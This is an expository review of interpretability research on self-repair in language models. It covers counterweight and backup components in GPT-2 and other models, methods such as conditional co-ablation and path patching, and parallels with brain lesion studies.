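Ahmad and colleagues argue that later components already oppose the ablated one in the clean run, rather than responding to damage. In their account, ablation reveals this opposition by weakening the signal that drives it. This is why they changed the core neurons in steps instead of removing them.

On their scale, a core neuron is at 1 with its clean value and at −1 with its value on the partner statement. If m is the midpoint of the two values and Δ is the partner's value minus the clean one, replacing the neuron's activation with v gives the dose

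λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

Suppose the neuron's activation is 4 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. On the true statement, m is 3 and Δ is −2, so zeroing the neuron gives λ = 2 × 3/(−2) = −3, well beyond full reversal at λ = −1. On the false statement, Δ is +2, so zeroing the neuron gives λ = +3, which strengthens its normal signal for that statement.

| Replacement | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
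|---|---|---|
| Clean value | 1 | 1 |
| Partner's value | −1 | −1 |
| Midpoint, 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Dataset mean, here 3.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Zero | −3 | 3 |

The doses for zeroing average to zero over the pair, which hides that the ablation reversed the signal on one statement and exaggerated it on the other. Mean ablation usually gives smaller doses, but not for every pair. If the neuron's activations were 4 and 3.8, a dataset mean of 3.5 would give a dose of −4 on the first statement, because the two activations are close together. In the paper's data, mean ablation produced doses as large as 5.1 in either direction.

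Resampling adds another source of variation. With a balanced set of true and false statements as donors, a donor is equally likely to be of the same kind as the original statement or of the opposite kind. A donor of the same kind gives a dose near 1 and changes little, while one of the opposite kind gives a dose near −1, which amounts to a full reversal. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that this accounts for some of the apparent noise in earlier measurements of self-repair. They derive this from their model and did not reanalyse the earlier experiments.

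### A straight-line law

For each later unit, Ahmad and colleagues measured its contribution E at several doses, using the total-effect method from the previous section. They propose that, between full reversal and the clean state,

E(λ) = own + γλ

The term "own" is the unit's contribution when the core neurons carry no signal about truth, and γ is the slope. A unit with negative γ contributes more as the core signal weakens and is called a counterweight. A unit with positive γ passes the signal on and is called a relay. Of the 81 units tested, 68 responded reliably, 52 as counterweights and 16 as relays. Of the other 13, seven had slopes close to zero and six narrowly missed the threshold for significance.

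One neuron in the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B is an example of a counterweight. Its fitted line has an intercept of about −1.79 and a slope of about −1.16. In the clean run, it lowers the preference for the right verdict by about 2.9. At full reversal (λ = −1), it lowers that preference by only about 0.5, so an experimenter would record 2.4 of compensation even though the neuron still lowers the preference. It raises the preference only beyond full reversal, and replacing its activation at λ = −1 improves the model's answer.

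The strongest counterweight in Gemma-2-9B changes sign sooner. It opposes the right verdict in the clean run but supports it at full reversal, where it restores 17% of the preference that the swap had removed on true statements and 25% on false ones. Part of this apparent rescue is a response to the partner's signal, which the experimenter has inserted and which Li and Janson would call spoofing. At negative doses, that signal makes the core neurons promote the *wrong* verdict, so a unit that steadily opposes whatever the core promotes will favour the right one and look like a backup.

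The same analysis of GPT-2 small also applied the law to the original puzzle, using 300 pairs of indirect object sentences with the names exchanged. The researchers moved name movers 9.6 and 9.9 in steps towards their values on the partner sentence. Of the ten heads in the published circuit that lie in later layers and can therefore respond, seven followed the law, all as counterweights. Head 10.7, the copy-suppression head that normally works against the name movers, had by far the steepest slope, −0.886. The next steepest was −0.127. The slopes of all seven backup name movers in the test, the best-known backups, add up to only about −0.32, so on this measure they compensated less together than 10.7 did alone.

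Head 11.10, the second negative name mover, was the exception among the other three heads because its response fell and then rose. When the researchers also fixed 10.7 in step with the name movers, the response of 11.10 became almost straight, with a line explaining 97% of its variation, up from 41%. Much of the signal had been reaching 11.10 through 10.7. Two simple responses in sequence can therefore produce a complicated one, so an irregular result is not always evidence of a new mechanism.

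The weights also give some support. Within each of the four larger models, units whose input weights aligned more closely with the core neurons' output tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. This alignment exists before any ablation, but it can't predict whether a unit is a counterweight or a relay. It also correlates with the size of a unit's clean contribution about as strongly as with the slope. A unit that only switched on after an ablation would need suitable input weights too, so the correlation doesn't show that the opposition is always active.

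### Why 4.5% and 30% can both be right

Rushing and Nanda report that 30% of a removed head's direct effect comes back because normalisation scales up the whole remaining logit. Ahmad and colleagues report that, in the changes they audited, this scaling could produce at most 4.5% of the change in a single later unit's contribution. The two figures have different denominators, so they don't contradict each other.

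With a divisor ratio of 1.02, a later unit that contributes −0.5 in the clean run would contribute −0.51 through scaling alone, a change of 0.01. The same ratio repaired 0.19 in the earlier example, or 38% of the head's lost contribution, because it applied to a logit of nearly 10. So normalisation can change the final logit substantially while barely changing any one unit's contribution. Scaling also can't explain why the Gemma neuron's contribution went from negative to positive, because it can't change a contribution's sign.

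The interventions also differ. Removing a head tends to reduce the residual stream's norm, whereas swapping a neuron's value substitutes another, which at extreme doses can be larger than the original and increase the norm. The 4.5% figure comes from one Qwen neuron at a dose of −7. At full reversal, the largest share in the audit was 0.6%. The audit covered three prominent units in three models, with 50 statement pairs per model. Ahmad and colleagues say that the audit does not apply to deletion, and that experimenters who delete components should still hold the divisor fixed.

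### Whether anything switches on

Ahmad and colleagues claim that ablation releases opposition that was already present and recruits nothing new. Their straight lines are weaker evidence for this than they first appear, although they explained 65 to 91% of the variance at the half steps, with a typical error of 9% of a unit's range.

A simple switch can score just as well. For example, a unit might contribute nothing until the core signal has fallen to zero, then rise steadily to 1 at full reversal. Its values at the three fitted doses (1, 0 and −1) are 0, 0 and 1. The best line through them predicts 0.08 at a dose of 0.5 and 0.58 at −0.5, where the true values are 0 and 0.5. The line explains 89% of the variance at these two doses, with an error of 8% of the unit's range, even though the unit contributes nothing over half of the scale.

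The authors don't claim that a line is the best description. They report that joining neighbouring measurements with straight segments cut the squared error at the half steps to about a quarter of the line's, and that a quadratic curve cut it to about a sixth. They also found that allowing for curvature barely changes the slopes, but because the doses are symmetrical around zero, it would barely change the slope of the hypothetical switch either. In GPT-2 small they looked at curvature more directly, and nine of the ten heads curved less than a switch at the midpoint would, though a switch that came on earlier could still pass this test.

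The clean run provides better evidence. Many of the strongest counterweights lower the preference for the right verdict before anyone intervenes, so they are not dormant. Only part of this opposition is a response to the core neurons. Based on the fitted lines, a median of 39% of a unit's clean contribution, where it is measurable, comes from the core and the rest from other sources.

Some counterweights support the verdict instead of opposing it. One attention direction in Mistral-7B has an intercept of 0.302 and a slope of −0.083. According to the fit, it adds about 0.22 to the preference for the right verdict in the clean run and about 0.39 at full reversal. It supports the verdict more when the core signal disappears, much like the eight heads in the experiment by Gong and colleagues. "Release of opposition" describes the Qwen neuron well but is a poor description of this direction, which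 shares only the neuron's negative slope.

The test on GPT-2 small leaves even more room for dormant backups. Wang and colleagues found backups after removing all three name movers, but Ahmad and colleagues altered only two and left the third, 10.0, free to respond. A backup that stays inactive as long as any name mover is working would have stayed inactive in this experiment. Two of the backups, 10.1 and 10.6, had slopes indistinguishable from zero, as such a head would, but they may equally have responded too weakly to detect. With a different reference for the same measurements, all ten heads had reliable slopes.

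McGrath and colleagues found that, at some layers of Chinchilla, prompts with larger direct effects had proportionally more compensation. This doesn't establish that compensation grows gradually as the signal is lost. In one of their toy models, a backup contributes nothing while the original component is intact and supplies the entire missing value once that component is removed. This backup is a pure switch, yet its compensation is exactly proportional to the loss across prompts. Proportionality across prompts therefore can't replace a test that removes the signal in steps on the same prompt.

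Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not rule out a unit with almost no clean response that activates only under ablation. They say finding one would refute their wider conjecture. A stricter test would change all three name movers together, in small steps close to the clean value. The first step should produce a response from a standing counterweight but not from a dormant backup. The smallest step in the published experiment was already a quarter of the way to full reversal.

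For now, the law applies to a narrow set of cases. The results cover mainly one task and a hand-picked type of unit, and they come only from the token position where the model gives its verdict, on pairs it judged correctly. The work is also a preprint. It shows convincingly that much of what looks like recruitment can be a change in something already active, but not that all self-repair is of this kind or that these units account for most of it. In Llama-3-8B, overriding the most prominent counterweight at full reversal reduced the model's remaining preference on true statements by less than 2%.

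### Why networks compensate at all

Dropout can't be the whole explanation, since compensation also occurs in a model trained without it. McGrath and colleagues suggest that compensation may still be useful during training. If weight updates occasionally break a component, networks that still work without it would have an advantage, so these failures would act as a natural form of dropout. McGrath and colleagues stress that this is conjecture. Testing it would require following a model through training, finding components that suddenly fail, and checking whether backups become more common afterwards. They also mention superposition as another possible cause but do not develop the idea. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap.

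Rushing and Nanda first assumed that self-repair served a purpose in the model, but became more doubtful when they found the normalisation effect. Dividing by the stream's length is useful in training for other reasons, and its tendency to soften ablations is accidental. They suspect that more instances of self-repair will turn out to be similar side effects, which look purposeful only because the experimenter has put the network in an unusual state.

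Erasure may be another side effect. If negative name movers reduce the model's confidence, as Wang and colleagues speculated, they are useful on every input. They would also suppress the prediction less whenever an ablation weakened it, even though training didn't select them for that. This explanation doesn't require the network to have been damaged during training, and it fits the counterweights, which have most of their effect in the intact network.

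Ahmad and colleagues found the same counterweights in base models and their instruction-tuned versions, which also points to ordinary pretraining as the source. In the base version of Qwen, the leading counterweights restored 22 to 27% of the preference that the intervention had removed, compared with 9 to 10% after instruction tuning. The corresponding figures for Mistral were 24 to 25% and 8 to 11%.

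Side effects explain takeover less well. A tempering component can account for a head that stops lowering the right name's score, but not for several heads that begin to supply the name. Iterative inference explains those heads more naturally. They can copy names because that is useful on other text, and they don't do it in these sentences because an earlier head already has. On that view, the redundancy is real but its purpose is not repair, and the same head could be a backup on one prompt and the main head copying the name on the next.

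## Finding the components that take over

When one component can take over from another, ablating them one at a time can miss both. Suppose heads A and B can each supply the right answer alone, and the score is 2 when both are intact.

| Removed | Score | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 0 |
| A only | 2 | 0 |
| B only | 2 | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | 2 |

Ablating either head alone has an effect of zero, so neither head appears to matter. Joint ablation, which removes both in the same run, has an effect of 2. The interaction term is the joint effect minus the sum of the single effects, here 2 − (0 + 0) = 2. It is positive when components can compensate for each other and zero when their contributions add. If the answer required both heads, ablating one or both would have an effect of 2, and the interaction term would be 2 − (2 + 2) = −2.

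The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, divides the joint effect between the heads. Each head's share is the average loss from removing it, taken over every possible order of removal. Removing A first causes a loss of 0, and then removing B causes a loss of 2. If B is removed first, the two losses are swapped. Each head's share is therefore (0 + 2)/2 = 1, and the shares add up to the joint effect of 2.

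We can't determine from the interaction or the Shapley shares which head supplied the answer in the intact network. The table would be the same if A supplied it alone and B became active only when A was ablated. Only the heads' direct effects would show the difference.

Gong and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. Removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference by 0.28, and removing the eight backup name movers lowered it by 0.30. Removing all eleven together lowered it by 1.30, almost twice the 0.67 total from removing each one alone. About half of the original logit difference of 2.57 still remained, so other parts of the network must also help produce the answer.

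### Too many combinations to test

GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 triples and about 2 × 10⁴³ possible sets. Testing all the pairs is feasible in a model this small, but it misses redundancy among three or more heads. If any one of three heads is enough for the right answer, removing one or two of them changes nothing, so every single effect and pairwise interaction is zero. The loss of 2 appears only when all three are removed.

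Pairwise tests are still useful when there are only a few candidate components. Vaidyanathan and colleagues applied them to the early MLP layers of GPT-2 small on a task where the model completes a date range with a later year. Ablating the layer they label MLP1 lowered their measure by 0.374, and ablating MLP2 lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than if the two losses had simply added up.

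Random sampling also avoids testing every set. Gong and colleagues describe Neuron Shapley, which averages a neuron's effect over many sets of other neurons. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) use a related estimator in *AtP*. They patch random sets of components and, for each component, subtract the average effect of the sets without it from the average effect of the sets with it.

Suppose each component enters a set with probability p. In the two-head example, including A causes a loss only if B is also in the set, so A's estimated effect is 2p. At p = 0.5, this equals the Shapley share of 1, but at p = 0.01 it is only 0.02. With three interchangeable heads, A's estimated effect is 2p², or 0.0002 at p = 0.01. Kramár and colleagues want to estimate single effects, so they treat the influence of interactions as a bias. That influence is useful for finding backups, but it is only detectable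 with large random sets, which also disturb the network more.

Kramár and colleagues use this sampling to check attribution patching, a faster method that multiplies the change in a component's activation by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation. Two forward passes and one backward pass give estimates for every component. The estimates can be wrong when later layers offset most of a component's direct effect. If the direct effect is 1 and the offset is 0.9, the total effect is 0.1. If the gradient overstates the offset by 11%, the estimated total falls to almost zero, and the method misses the component.

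Their correction, GradDrop, repeats the estimate once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, which is equivalent to holding the layer's output at its clean value. When the blocked layer causes the offset, the estimate rises to 1. GradDrop averages the absolute values of these estimates, so the component no longer scores near zero. In Pythia-12B, it greatly improved the ranking of three neurons that attribution patching had missed, two of which had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effects. GradDrop finds components whose effects nearly cancel, but it does not identify which components would take over if those were removed.

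### AND, OR and ADDER gates

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes redundancy using three kinds of gate that combine the signals several components send to a later one. An AND gate needs all its inputs, an OR gate needs only one, and an ADDER gate sums them. In the table, each gate has two inputs and an output of 2 on the clean prompt.

| Gate | Loss from noising one input | Loss from noising both | Interaction | Gain from denoising one input |
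|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 2 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| OR | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| ADDER | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Noising alone misses part of an OR gate. A search that removes connections one by one discards the first input it tests, because removing that input makes no difference, and then keeps the second, which now matters. Only the order of testing determines which input is kept. Denoising, by contrast, finds at most part of an AND gate.

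Chen and colleagues therefore run both searches. They assign connections found only by noising to AND gates, those found only by denoising to OR gates, and those found by both to ADDER gates. The two searches have to return circuits of similar size. If noising returned twice as many connections as denoising, many ADDER connections would appear only in the noising results and be wrongly assigned to AND gates.

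Chen and colleagues tested this on three tasks in GPT-2 small. Removing a circuit found by the combined search did more damage than removing one with the same number of connections found by noising, so the combined search had missed less of the mechanism. Its results also varied less between random seeds. On the indirect object task, the OR gates almost always joined components with the same function. But the combined circuits did not reproduce the model's normal behaviour any better, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the circuits' advantage hard to demonstrate.

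As the opening section noted, an OR gate is an imperfect model of a dormant backup. If a head wrote nothing on the clean prompt because the name movers were working, patching its clean output into the corrupted run restores nothing. Denoising can therefore find a backup only if it was already partly active on the clean prompt.

### Conditional co-ablation

The method that Gong and colleagues propose starts from a set of known heads and looks for whatever becomes important without them:

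1. Run the intact network and record its logits.
2. Ablate each remaining head on its own and measure how much the logits change.
3. Ablate the known heads together and record the logits as a new reference.
4. With the known heads still ablated, ablate each remaining head again and measure the change from the new reference.
5. Subtract the result of step 2 from that of step 4, and rank the heads by this growth.

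The size of a change in the logits is its variance across the vocabulary, weighted by each token's probability in the clean run. Adding the same amount to every logit gives zero, which is correct because the probabilities don't change. Suppose two tokens have a probability of 0.5 each. With the known heads already ablated, ablating another head moves one logit by 0.6 and leaves the other unchanged. The variance is 0.09, and this is the head's effect. If its effect was 0.01 before the known heads were ablated, its growth is 0.08. A head with an effect of 0.09 both times has zero growth, even if it is important.

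The method can also detect redundancy that pairwise tests miss. With three interchangeable heads, removing A and B raises the effect of ablating C from 0 to 2, although all the pairwise interactions are zero. Gong and colleagues prove that the change in a head's effect on the logits equals the sum of all interactions, of any order, between that head and the removed ones. Positive and negative interactions can cancel in this sum, so a small change does not prove that the heads don't interact.

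Ranking the 141 remaining heads of GPT-2 small takes 283 runs over the prompts, compared with 567 for a pairwise version that tests each head with each name mover separately. The pairwise version was almost as accurate on this task, so higher-order interactions added little.

### Why the intact network can hide a backup

Gong and colleagues also prove that some common measurements on an intact network cannot distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. In a simplified version of their construction, the score is

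score = q + (1 − q)b

Here q is 1 when the known heads are present and 0 when they are gone, and b is the backup's output, which is normally 1. Another component, n, also outputs 1, but no later component uses that output.

In the intact network, q is 1, so the score is 1 whatever the value of b. Ablating either b or n has no effect, and the gradient of the score is zero for both. Since b and n also have the same activation, any method that ranks components using only activation, gradient and single-ablation effect must rank them equally. Without the known heads, the score equals b, so ablating b lowers it from 1 to 0, while ablating n still has no effect.

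The proof covers only measurements made on each component separately, and relationships between components can provide more information. Gong and colleagues ranked heads by how closely the size of their output varied with the size of the name movers' output. This recovered the backups nearly as well as conditional co-ablation did, without ablating anything, so an intact network can contain evidence of its backups that single ablations and gradients miss.

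### Recovering the backup name movers

Gong and colleagues tested whether their method, given the three name movers, would rank the eight backup name movers above the other 133 heads. Its AUROC was 0.941. Among scores based on separate measurements in the intact network, the best was an adapted version of GradDrop, at 0.665. Measuring each head's effect only after removing the name movers gave 0.758. But GradDrop reached 0.938 when they subtracted its score before the removal from its score afterwards, so comparing the two states matters more than how one measures the effect.

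Even when the AUROC is high, the top of the ranking can include components that are not backups. Four of the eight backups were in the top eight, and six were in the top 20.

The result also holds when the default replacement, zeros, is swapped for means (AUROC 0.974) or resampled values (0.961). Holding the normalisation divisors at their clean values raised the AUROC to 0.983, and the backups kept about 80% of their growth. Rescaling therefore cannot be the main source of the signal.

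As another control, Gong and colleagues tested whether any comparable disturbance would expose the same heads. They drew 5,000 random sets of three heads and chose the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and effect on the output distribution. Removing these sets gave an average AUROC of about 0.40, slightly worse than chance.

The labels may favour conditional co-ablation, however, because Wang and colleagues picked the backups partly by their effect after removing the name movers. To avoid this circularity, Gong and colleagues built a second reference set without removing anything. They chose five heads that attend to the right name and can copy it but contribute little in the intact network. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.983 on this set, and single ablation only 0.444, though choosing heads with weak contributions was bound to disadvantage single ablation.

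Denoising, which Gong and colleagues did not test, might be a fairer comparison. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the denoising effect of all 144 heads. Seven of the eight backups rank in the top 16, while the eighth, head 11.2, ranks 142nd. With the name movers excluded, these ranks give an AUROC of about 0.86. The comparison is rough because the prompts and replacements differ, and denoising uses the right answer, which conditional co-ablation does not need. Still, much of the gap between 0.665 and 0.941 may come from the weak methods Gong and colleagues chose for comparison.

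### Do these heads carry the repair?

When the name movers are lost, the direct contribution of the eight labelled backups rises by 1.11, from 0.57 to 1.68, as described in the opening section. The combined contribution of the other 133 heads rises by 1.16, from −0.77 to +0.39, so the backups account for only about half of the increase among heads. The rest includes the response of the negative name movers, which fits Ahmad and colleagues' finding that head 10.7 responds more strongly than any backup they tested.

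A freezing test can show whether a component's response affects the answer. The experimenter removes the known heads, holds a suspected backup at its clean output so that it cannot respond, and measures the additional loss. In the second toy network from the opening section, removing A leaves a logit of 2.5. Also holding C at its clean value of 0.5 lowers the logit to 0.5, so C's response accounted for 2 logits of the repair.

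In GPT-2 small, freezing the eight labelled backups lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. Freezing the top eight heads from conditional co-ablation lowered it by 0.90, compared with 0.27 for random heads, although the random results varied widely. A larger drop does not always mean a better selection. Freezing the eight heads whose output size varied most closely with that of the name movers lowered it by 1.97, but only three of them were labelled backups.

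Freezing also creates an unusual state in which the backups behave as if the name movers were present, even though they are gone. Later components may respond to that mismatch, so the additional loss is not an exact measure of the repair.

Gong and colleagues then tested whether the recovered heads complete the circuit. They kept a circuit's heads active, replaced all the others with their means, and measured how much the logit difference fell when they removed the name movers. Incompleteness is the gap between this drop and the drop from the same removal in the full model. If the logit difference falls by 0.3 in the full model and by 0.8 in the circuit, incompleteness is 0.5.

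The table compares circuits completed with eight heads chosen in different ways. The last two columns come from a separate test. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and the chosen heads, then compared the result with removing the name movers and the labelled backups. Lower is better in every column.

| Added heads | Incompleteness | Difference in logit difference | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
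| None | 0.47 | | |
| Random | 0.50 | 1.24 | 0.47 |
| Largest effect after removal | 0.18 | 1.71 | 0.46 |
| Largest growth | 0.24 | 0.99 | 0.17 |

Heads chosen by their effect after removal closed the gap further than heads chosen by growth, but removing them was less like removing the labelled backups. Measured by the logit difference, even removing random heads was a closer match. A circuit can therefore reproduce the size of the full model's response with the wrong components. Even the heads chosen by growth match the labelled backups only loosely, since 0.99 is large compared with the total drop of 1.30 from removing the name movers and the labelled backups.

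Results beyond this task are weaker. Gong and colleagues removed four types of heads in GPT-2 small, using three prompt formats for each, and froze each remaining head in turn to measure how much it contributed to the repair. The rank correlation between a head's contribution and its growth was positive in 11 of 12 cases but averaged only +0.123. The average was +0.204 for name movers and +0.030 for heads that detect a repeated name.

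They also looked for heads that compensate for the loss of induction heads in eight other models. In every model, removing the ten heads their method selected, along with the induction heads, did more damage than removing random ones. But GradDrop did slightly better when averaged over model families, and it doesn't require knowing which heads will be removed. The method's large advantage on the indirect object task may therefore not extend to other circuits.

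### Following a signal along particular routes

Freezing a head blocks every route through it. Path patching can be more selective because it changes only what one component sends to another. For instance, it can test whether a signal from name mover 9.9 reaches head 11.10 directly or through 10.7. Vaidyanathan and colleagues define the underlying quantity, a path-specific effect, as the effect that travels along a chosen set of connections while all others keep their baseline values.

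Path patching also has the problem of too many combinations. If ten components lie in sequence between a sender and a receiver, and each can read from all the earlier ones, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible routes. Researchers therefore need a hypothesis about which routes to test, and conditional co-ablation can suggest where those routes should end.

### Interactions inside a single patch

Even when an experimenter patches only one component, the result can include interactions with the rest of the network. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show this by comparing noising and denoising for the same component and pair of prompts:

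noising effect = denoising effect + interaction

In the two-head example, suppose the second prompt gives neither head the information it needs, so its score is 0. Noising A in the clean run has no effect, because B still supplies the answer. Denoising A in the run on the second prompt raises the score from 0 to 2. The interaction is therefore 0 − 2 = −2. This has the opposite sign to the joint-ablation term because it compares A's effect when B works with A's effect when B does not.

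Name mover 9.9 behaves much like head A. When the second inputs are prompts with three unrelated names, its denoising effect is 2.575, but an interaction of −2.281 reduces its noising effect to 0.294. Name mover 9.6 has a denoising effect of 1.085 and a noising effect of −0.473, so disrupting it slightly improves the model's answer. It ranks 142nd out of 144 heads by noising effect.

Denoising can also miss components that matter. Head 5.5, an induction head that helps detect the repeated name, has a noising effect of 1.082 but a denoising effect of just 0.020. Its output helps only if later heads can use it, and restoring head 5.5 alone in the corrupted run does not restore those heads.

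A negative interaction also does not prove that a head is a backup for the name movers. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found negative interactions for heads 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0, which resemble name movers, but ablating the name movers barely changed these heads' noising effects. The same ablation raised head 10.2's effect from 0.05 to 0.31. Head 11.2's effect changed most, from −0.36 to +0.24, although this head attends mainly to the repeated name. Head 11.2 accounts for more than half of the net increase across the eight labelled backups, so the label covers heads that respond very differently.

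Interactions between heads can also make the damage worse. Ablating all 144 heads lowered the logit difference by 3.68, while ablating only the 26 heads in the circuit lowered it by 4.75. The other 118 heads help when the circuit is intact but push the model towards the wrong name when it is ablated.

### Where the two problems meet

The size of the interaction depends partly on how different the two prompts are. If M is the patched component and B is everything that bypasses it, Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

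|interaction| ≤ ‖δM‖ × ‖δB‖ × K

Here δM and δB are the changes in M and B between the two prompts, and K is the greatest curvature of the later computation over the region between the four runs. If the later computation is linear, K is zero and there is no interaction.

Suppose the later computation multiplies a component's output m by another signal b. On the clean prompt, m is 3 and b is 2, and on the other prompt both are 1. Noising m lowers the result from 6 to 2, a loss of 4. Denoising it raises the result from 1 to 3, a gain of 2. The interaction is the difference between these two effects, which is 2. If m were 5 on the clean prompt, the noising and denoising effects would be 8 and 4, and the interaction would double to 4.

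Real models follow a similar pattern. In GPT-2 small, noising and denoising ranked the heads almost identically on a task where the prompts differ in a single word, with a rank correlation of 0.996. On the indirect object task, the correlation was 0.919 when the second prompt swapped the names and 0.509 when it used three unrelated names. In GPT-2 Medium, the correlation with unrelated names was only 0.15.

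Self-repair is a kind of interaction, because a backup's effect depends on whether other components are working. A replacement value far from the original allows more of these interactions, and it can also put the network in a state that no input produces. The interaction term includes both self-repair and the network's response to such a state, so its size alone doesn't show whether a backup or a hidden pathway is responsible.

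Using very similar prompts reduces both problems but can hide the mechanism under study. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues swapped the names instead of using three unrelated ones, all four induction heads ranked outside the top 26 under noising, including head 5.5, which had ranked second. Both versions of a swapped prompt contain a repeated name, so patching between them preserves part of what these heads detect.

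## Compensation after brain lesions and inactivations

Neuroscientists have long disabled parts of the brain to learn what they do, but this can lead to two opposite errors. Suddenly silencing a region can disturb other regions that depend on it, so an animal may fail at a task that the silenced region doesn't perform. If researchers instead destroy a region and test the animal weeks later, an important region can look unnecessary because the rest of the brain has had time to recover.

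Suppose an intact animal scores 4 on some task, and an experimenter removes region X.

| What X does | Score just after removal | Score weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Supplies half the score, and nothing replaces it | 2 | 2 |
| Supplies half the score, and other regions come to replace it | 2 | 4 |
| Supplies none of the score, but region Y works badly without X until it adjusts | 2 | 4 |

The last two rows have the same scores, although X performs part of the task in one and none of it in the other. *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* describes this ambiguity in permanent lesions, where behaviour can recover either because the region was never directly involved or because another region compensated for its loss. A region has an instructive role if it supplies information that the behaviour needs, and a permissive role if it only allows other regions to work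 normally. *What can we learn from inactivation studies?* reports an argument that recovery from a permanent lesion is a hallmark of a permissive role, but the second row shows how behaviour could also recover after the loss of an instructive region.

### Disturbances at a distance

The disturbance of region Y is an example of diaschisis, a term the neurologist von Monakow coined in 1914. Carrera and Tononi (2014), in *Diaschisis*, define it as the changes that a local injury directly causes in distant parts of the brain. To count as diaschisis, the changes should also correlate with behaviour and tend to return to normal with time. They distinguish diaschisis from vicariation, in which intact areas take over the functions of damaged ones, but add that the two are hard to separate because the brain probably starts to reorganise immediately or very soon after an injury.

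A brain lesion can cause an easily seen change in a distant region that has no known effect on behaviour. After a stroke in one half of the cerebrum, metabolism and blood flow can fall in the opposite half of the cerebellum, which has lost its usual excitatory input. According to Carrera and Tononi, no one has tied this change to definite symptoms. The link to symptoms is clearer for lesions deeper in the brain. One patient developed amnesia after a stroke in the left anterior thalamus, and scans showed reduced glucose use in the posterior cingulate cortex, which the stroke had not damaged. The contrast resembles the one Grant and colleagues draw between harmless and pernicious divergence, since in both fields an abnormal state matters only if another part of the system responds to it.

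Otchy, Ölveczky and colleagues found a disturbance of this kind by accident in a 2015 study, as recounted in Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*. They had trained rats to press a lever in a certain pattern. When they injected muscimol, a drug that temporarily shuts off neurons, into the part of the motor cortex involved in paw movement, the rats could no longer do the task. During an injection, Ölveczky damaged one rat's motor cortex and decided to destroy that part permanently with a toxin. Ten days later the rat pressed the lever correctly, although it had not performed the task since the damage.

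The researchers found the same difference between temporary and permanent removal in additional rats. They also used light to make motor cortex neurons fire, and this impaired the lever presses too, so the disturbance did not depend on silencing the neurons.

The argument depends on the ten days without practice, because the researchers reasoned that a brain can't switch to a different circuit without practising. If that is right, the rat had not learned a new way to press the lever, and the destroyed tissue had never been necessary. Muscimol must then have caused the failure by shutting down other circuits that were necessary.

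The group next studied zebra finches, whose song circuits had already been mapped in detail. A region called Nif connects to neurons that are crucial for singing, but permanently destroying it does not stop finches from singing. When the group silenced Nif temporarily with muscimol, the songs lost their structure. *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* describes a songbird experiment in which silencing one region disrupted behaviour by altering activity in a downstream area. The behaviour recovered once that area had adjusted its activity.

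This explanation makes the rat result harder to interpret, because it describes a kind of recovery that involves no relearning. Caltech's *Birds Overcome Brain Damage to Sing Again* reports later work in which finches regained their song after brain damage without practising. The rats' ten days away from the task therefore rule out relearning by practice, but the surviving regions may still have adjusted during that time. The result shows that the motor cortex isn't needed for the learned lever presses, but not that it contributed nothing to them before the injury.

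Whether a movement requires the cortex may also depend on the task. *Cortex commands the performance of skilled movement* used light to inhibit the cortex briefly and found that animals needed it to start and carry out a reach for a food pellet. The paper suggests that animals must learn a time interval to press a lever, but the pellet's exact location to reach for it. In an earlier lesion study of the lever task, by Kawai and colleagues, performance did drop significantly in one unusual animal that made precise movements to the lever. But the reaching experiment relied on sudden inhibition, so it is open to the objection that Ölveczky's group raised.

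In *Complications of Brain Manipulations*, Williams quotes Tononi as saying that the 2015 study demonstrated effects at a distance more explicitly than anyone had before. The closest neural network counterpart to inactivating Nif with muscimol is zero ablation, because muscimol cuts off Nif's normal input to downstream regions and leaves them in the equivalent of an off-distribution state. Making neurons fire with light is closer to resampling or adding noise, since it can insert a misleading signal.

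The finch's brain eventually adapted to the missing input. Because animals can adapt in this way, waiting after a lesion can partly separate the immediate disturbance from the loss of information. Waiting doesn't help with a network whose weights are frozen, and the disturbance affects every measurement, however many times an experimenter repeats the ablation.

Some disturbances persist, however. In 1966, James Sprague described cats that ignored objects on one side after he had removed a large part of the visual cortex in the opposite hemisphere. When he then removed the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps direct the eyes and head, on the side opposite the first lesion, the cats began to respond to those objects again. The usual explanation is that the cortical lesion had left the two colliculi out of balance, with one suppressing the other, and that the second lesion removed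 the source of the suppression.

The Sprague effect shows that the surviving brain retained the ability to orient to the neglected side after the first lesion, so judging from that lesion alone would overstate how much the ability depended on the cortex. In joint ablation, a second removal can expose a loss that compensation had hidden, but it can also restore function by stopping an intact part from interfering. A researcher who looks only for extra damage would miss the second effect.

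### From fractions of a second to months

Recovery can cause the opposite error by hiding a region's role. Whether it does depends on how fast the brain compensates, and in some experiments the brain compensates before the animal responds.

In *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, Li, Daie and colleagues (2016) silenced the premotor cortex of mice that were preparing a movement. When they silenced a large part of one hemisphere, the network quickly restored the activity that drives the specific upcoming movement. When they silenced both hemispheres, the difference in activity between planned movements did not return. After the researchers cut the corpus callosum, the fibres that join the two hemispheres, each hemisphere could still maintain its preparatory activity alone. The hemispheres therefore hold the plan redundantly, and if one is disturbed, the other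 can restore it.

Chen, Kang and colleagues (2021) followed this up in *Modularity and robustness of frontal cortical networks* by recording from both hemispheres at once. Mice felt the position of a pole with their whiskers, waited 1.7 seconds, and then licked left or right to report it. Briefly silencing one hemisphere during the wait lowered accuracy only from 83.9% to 77.3%, across 79 sessions with 27 mice. By the end of the wait, neurons' firing rates again differed between trial types, by 2.24 spikes per second compared with 2.87 in trials without silencing.

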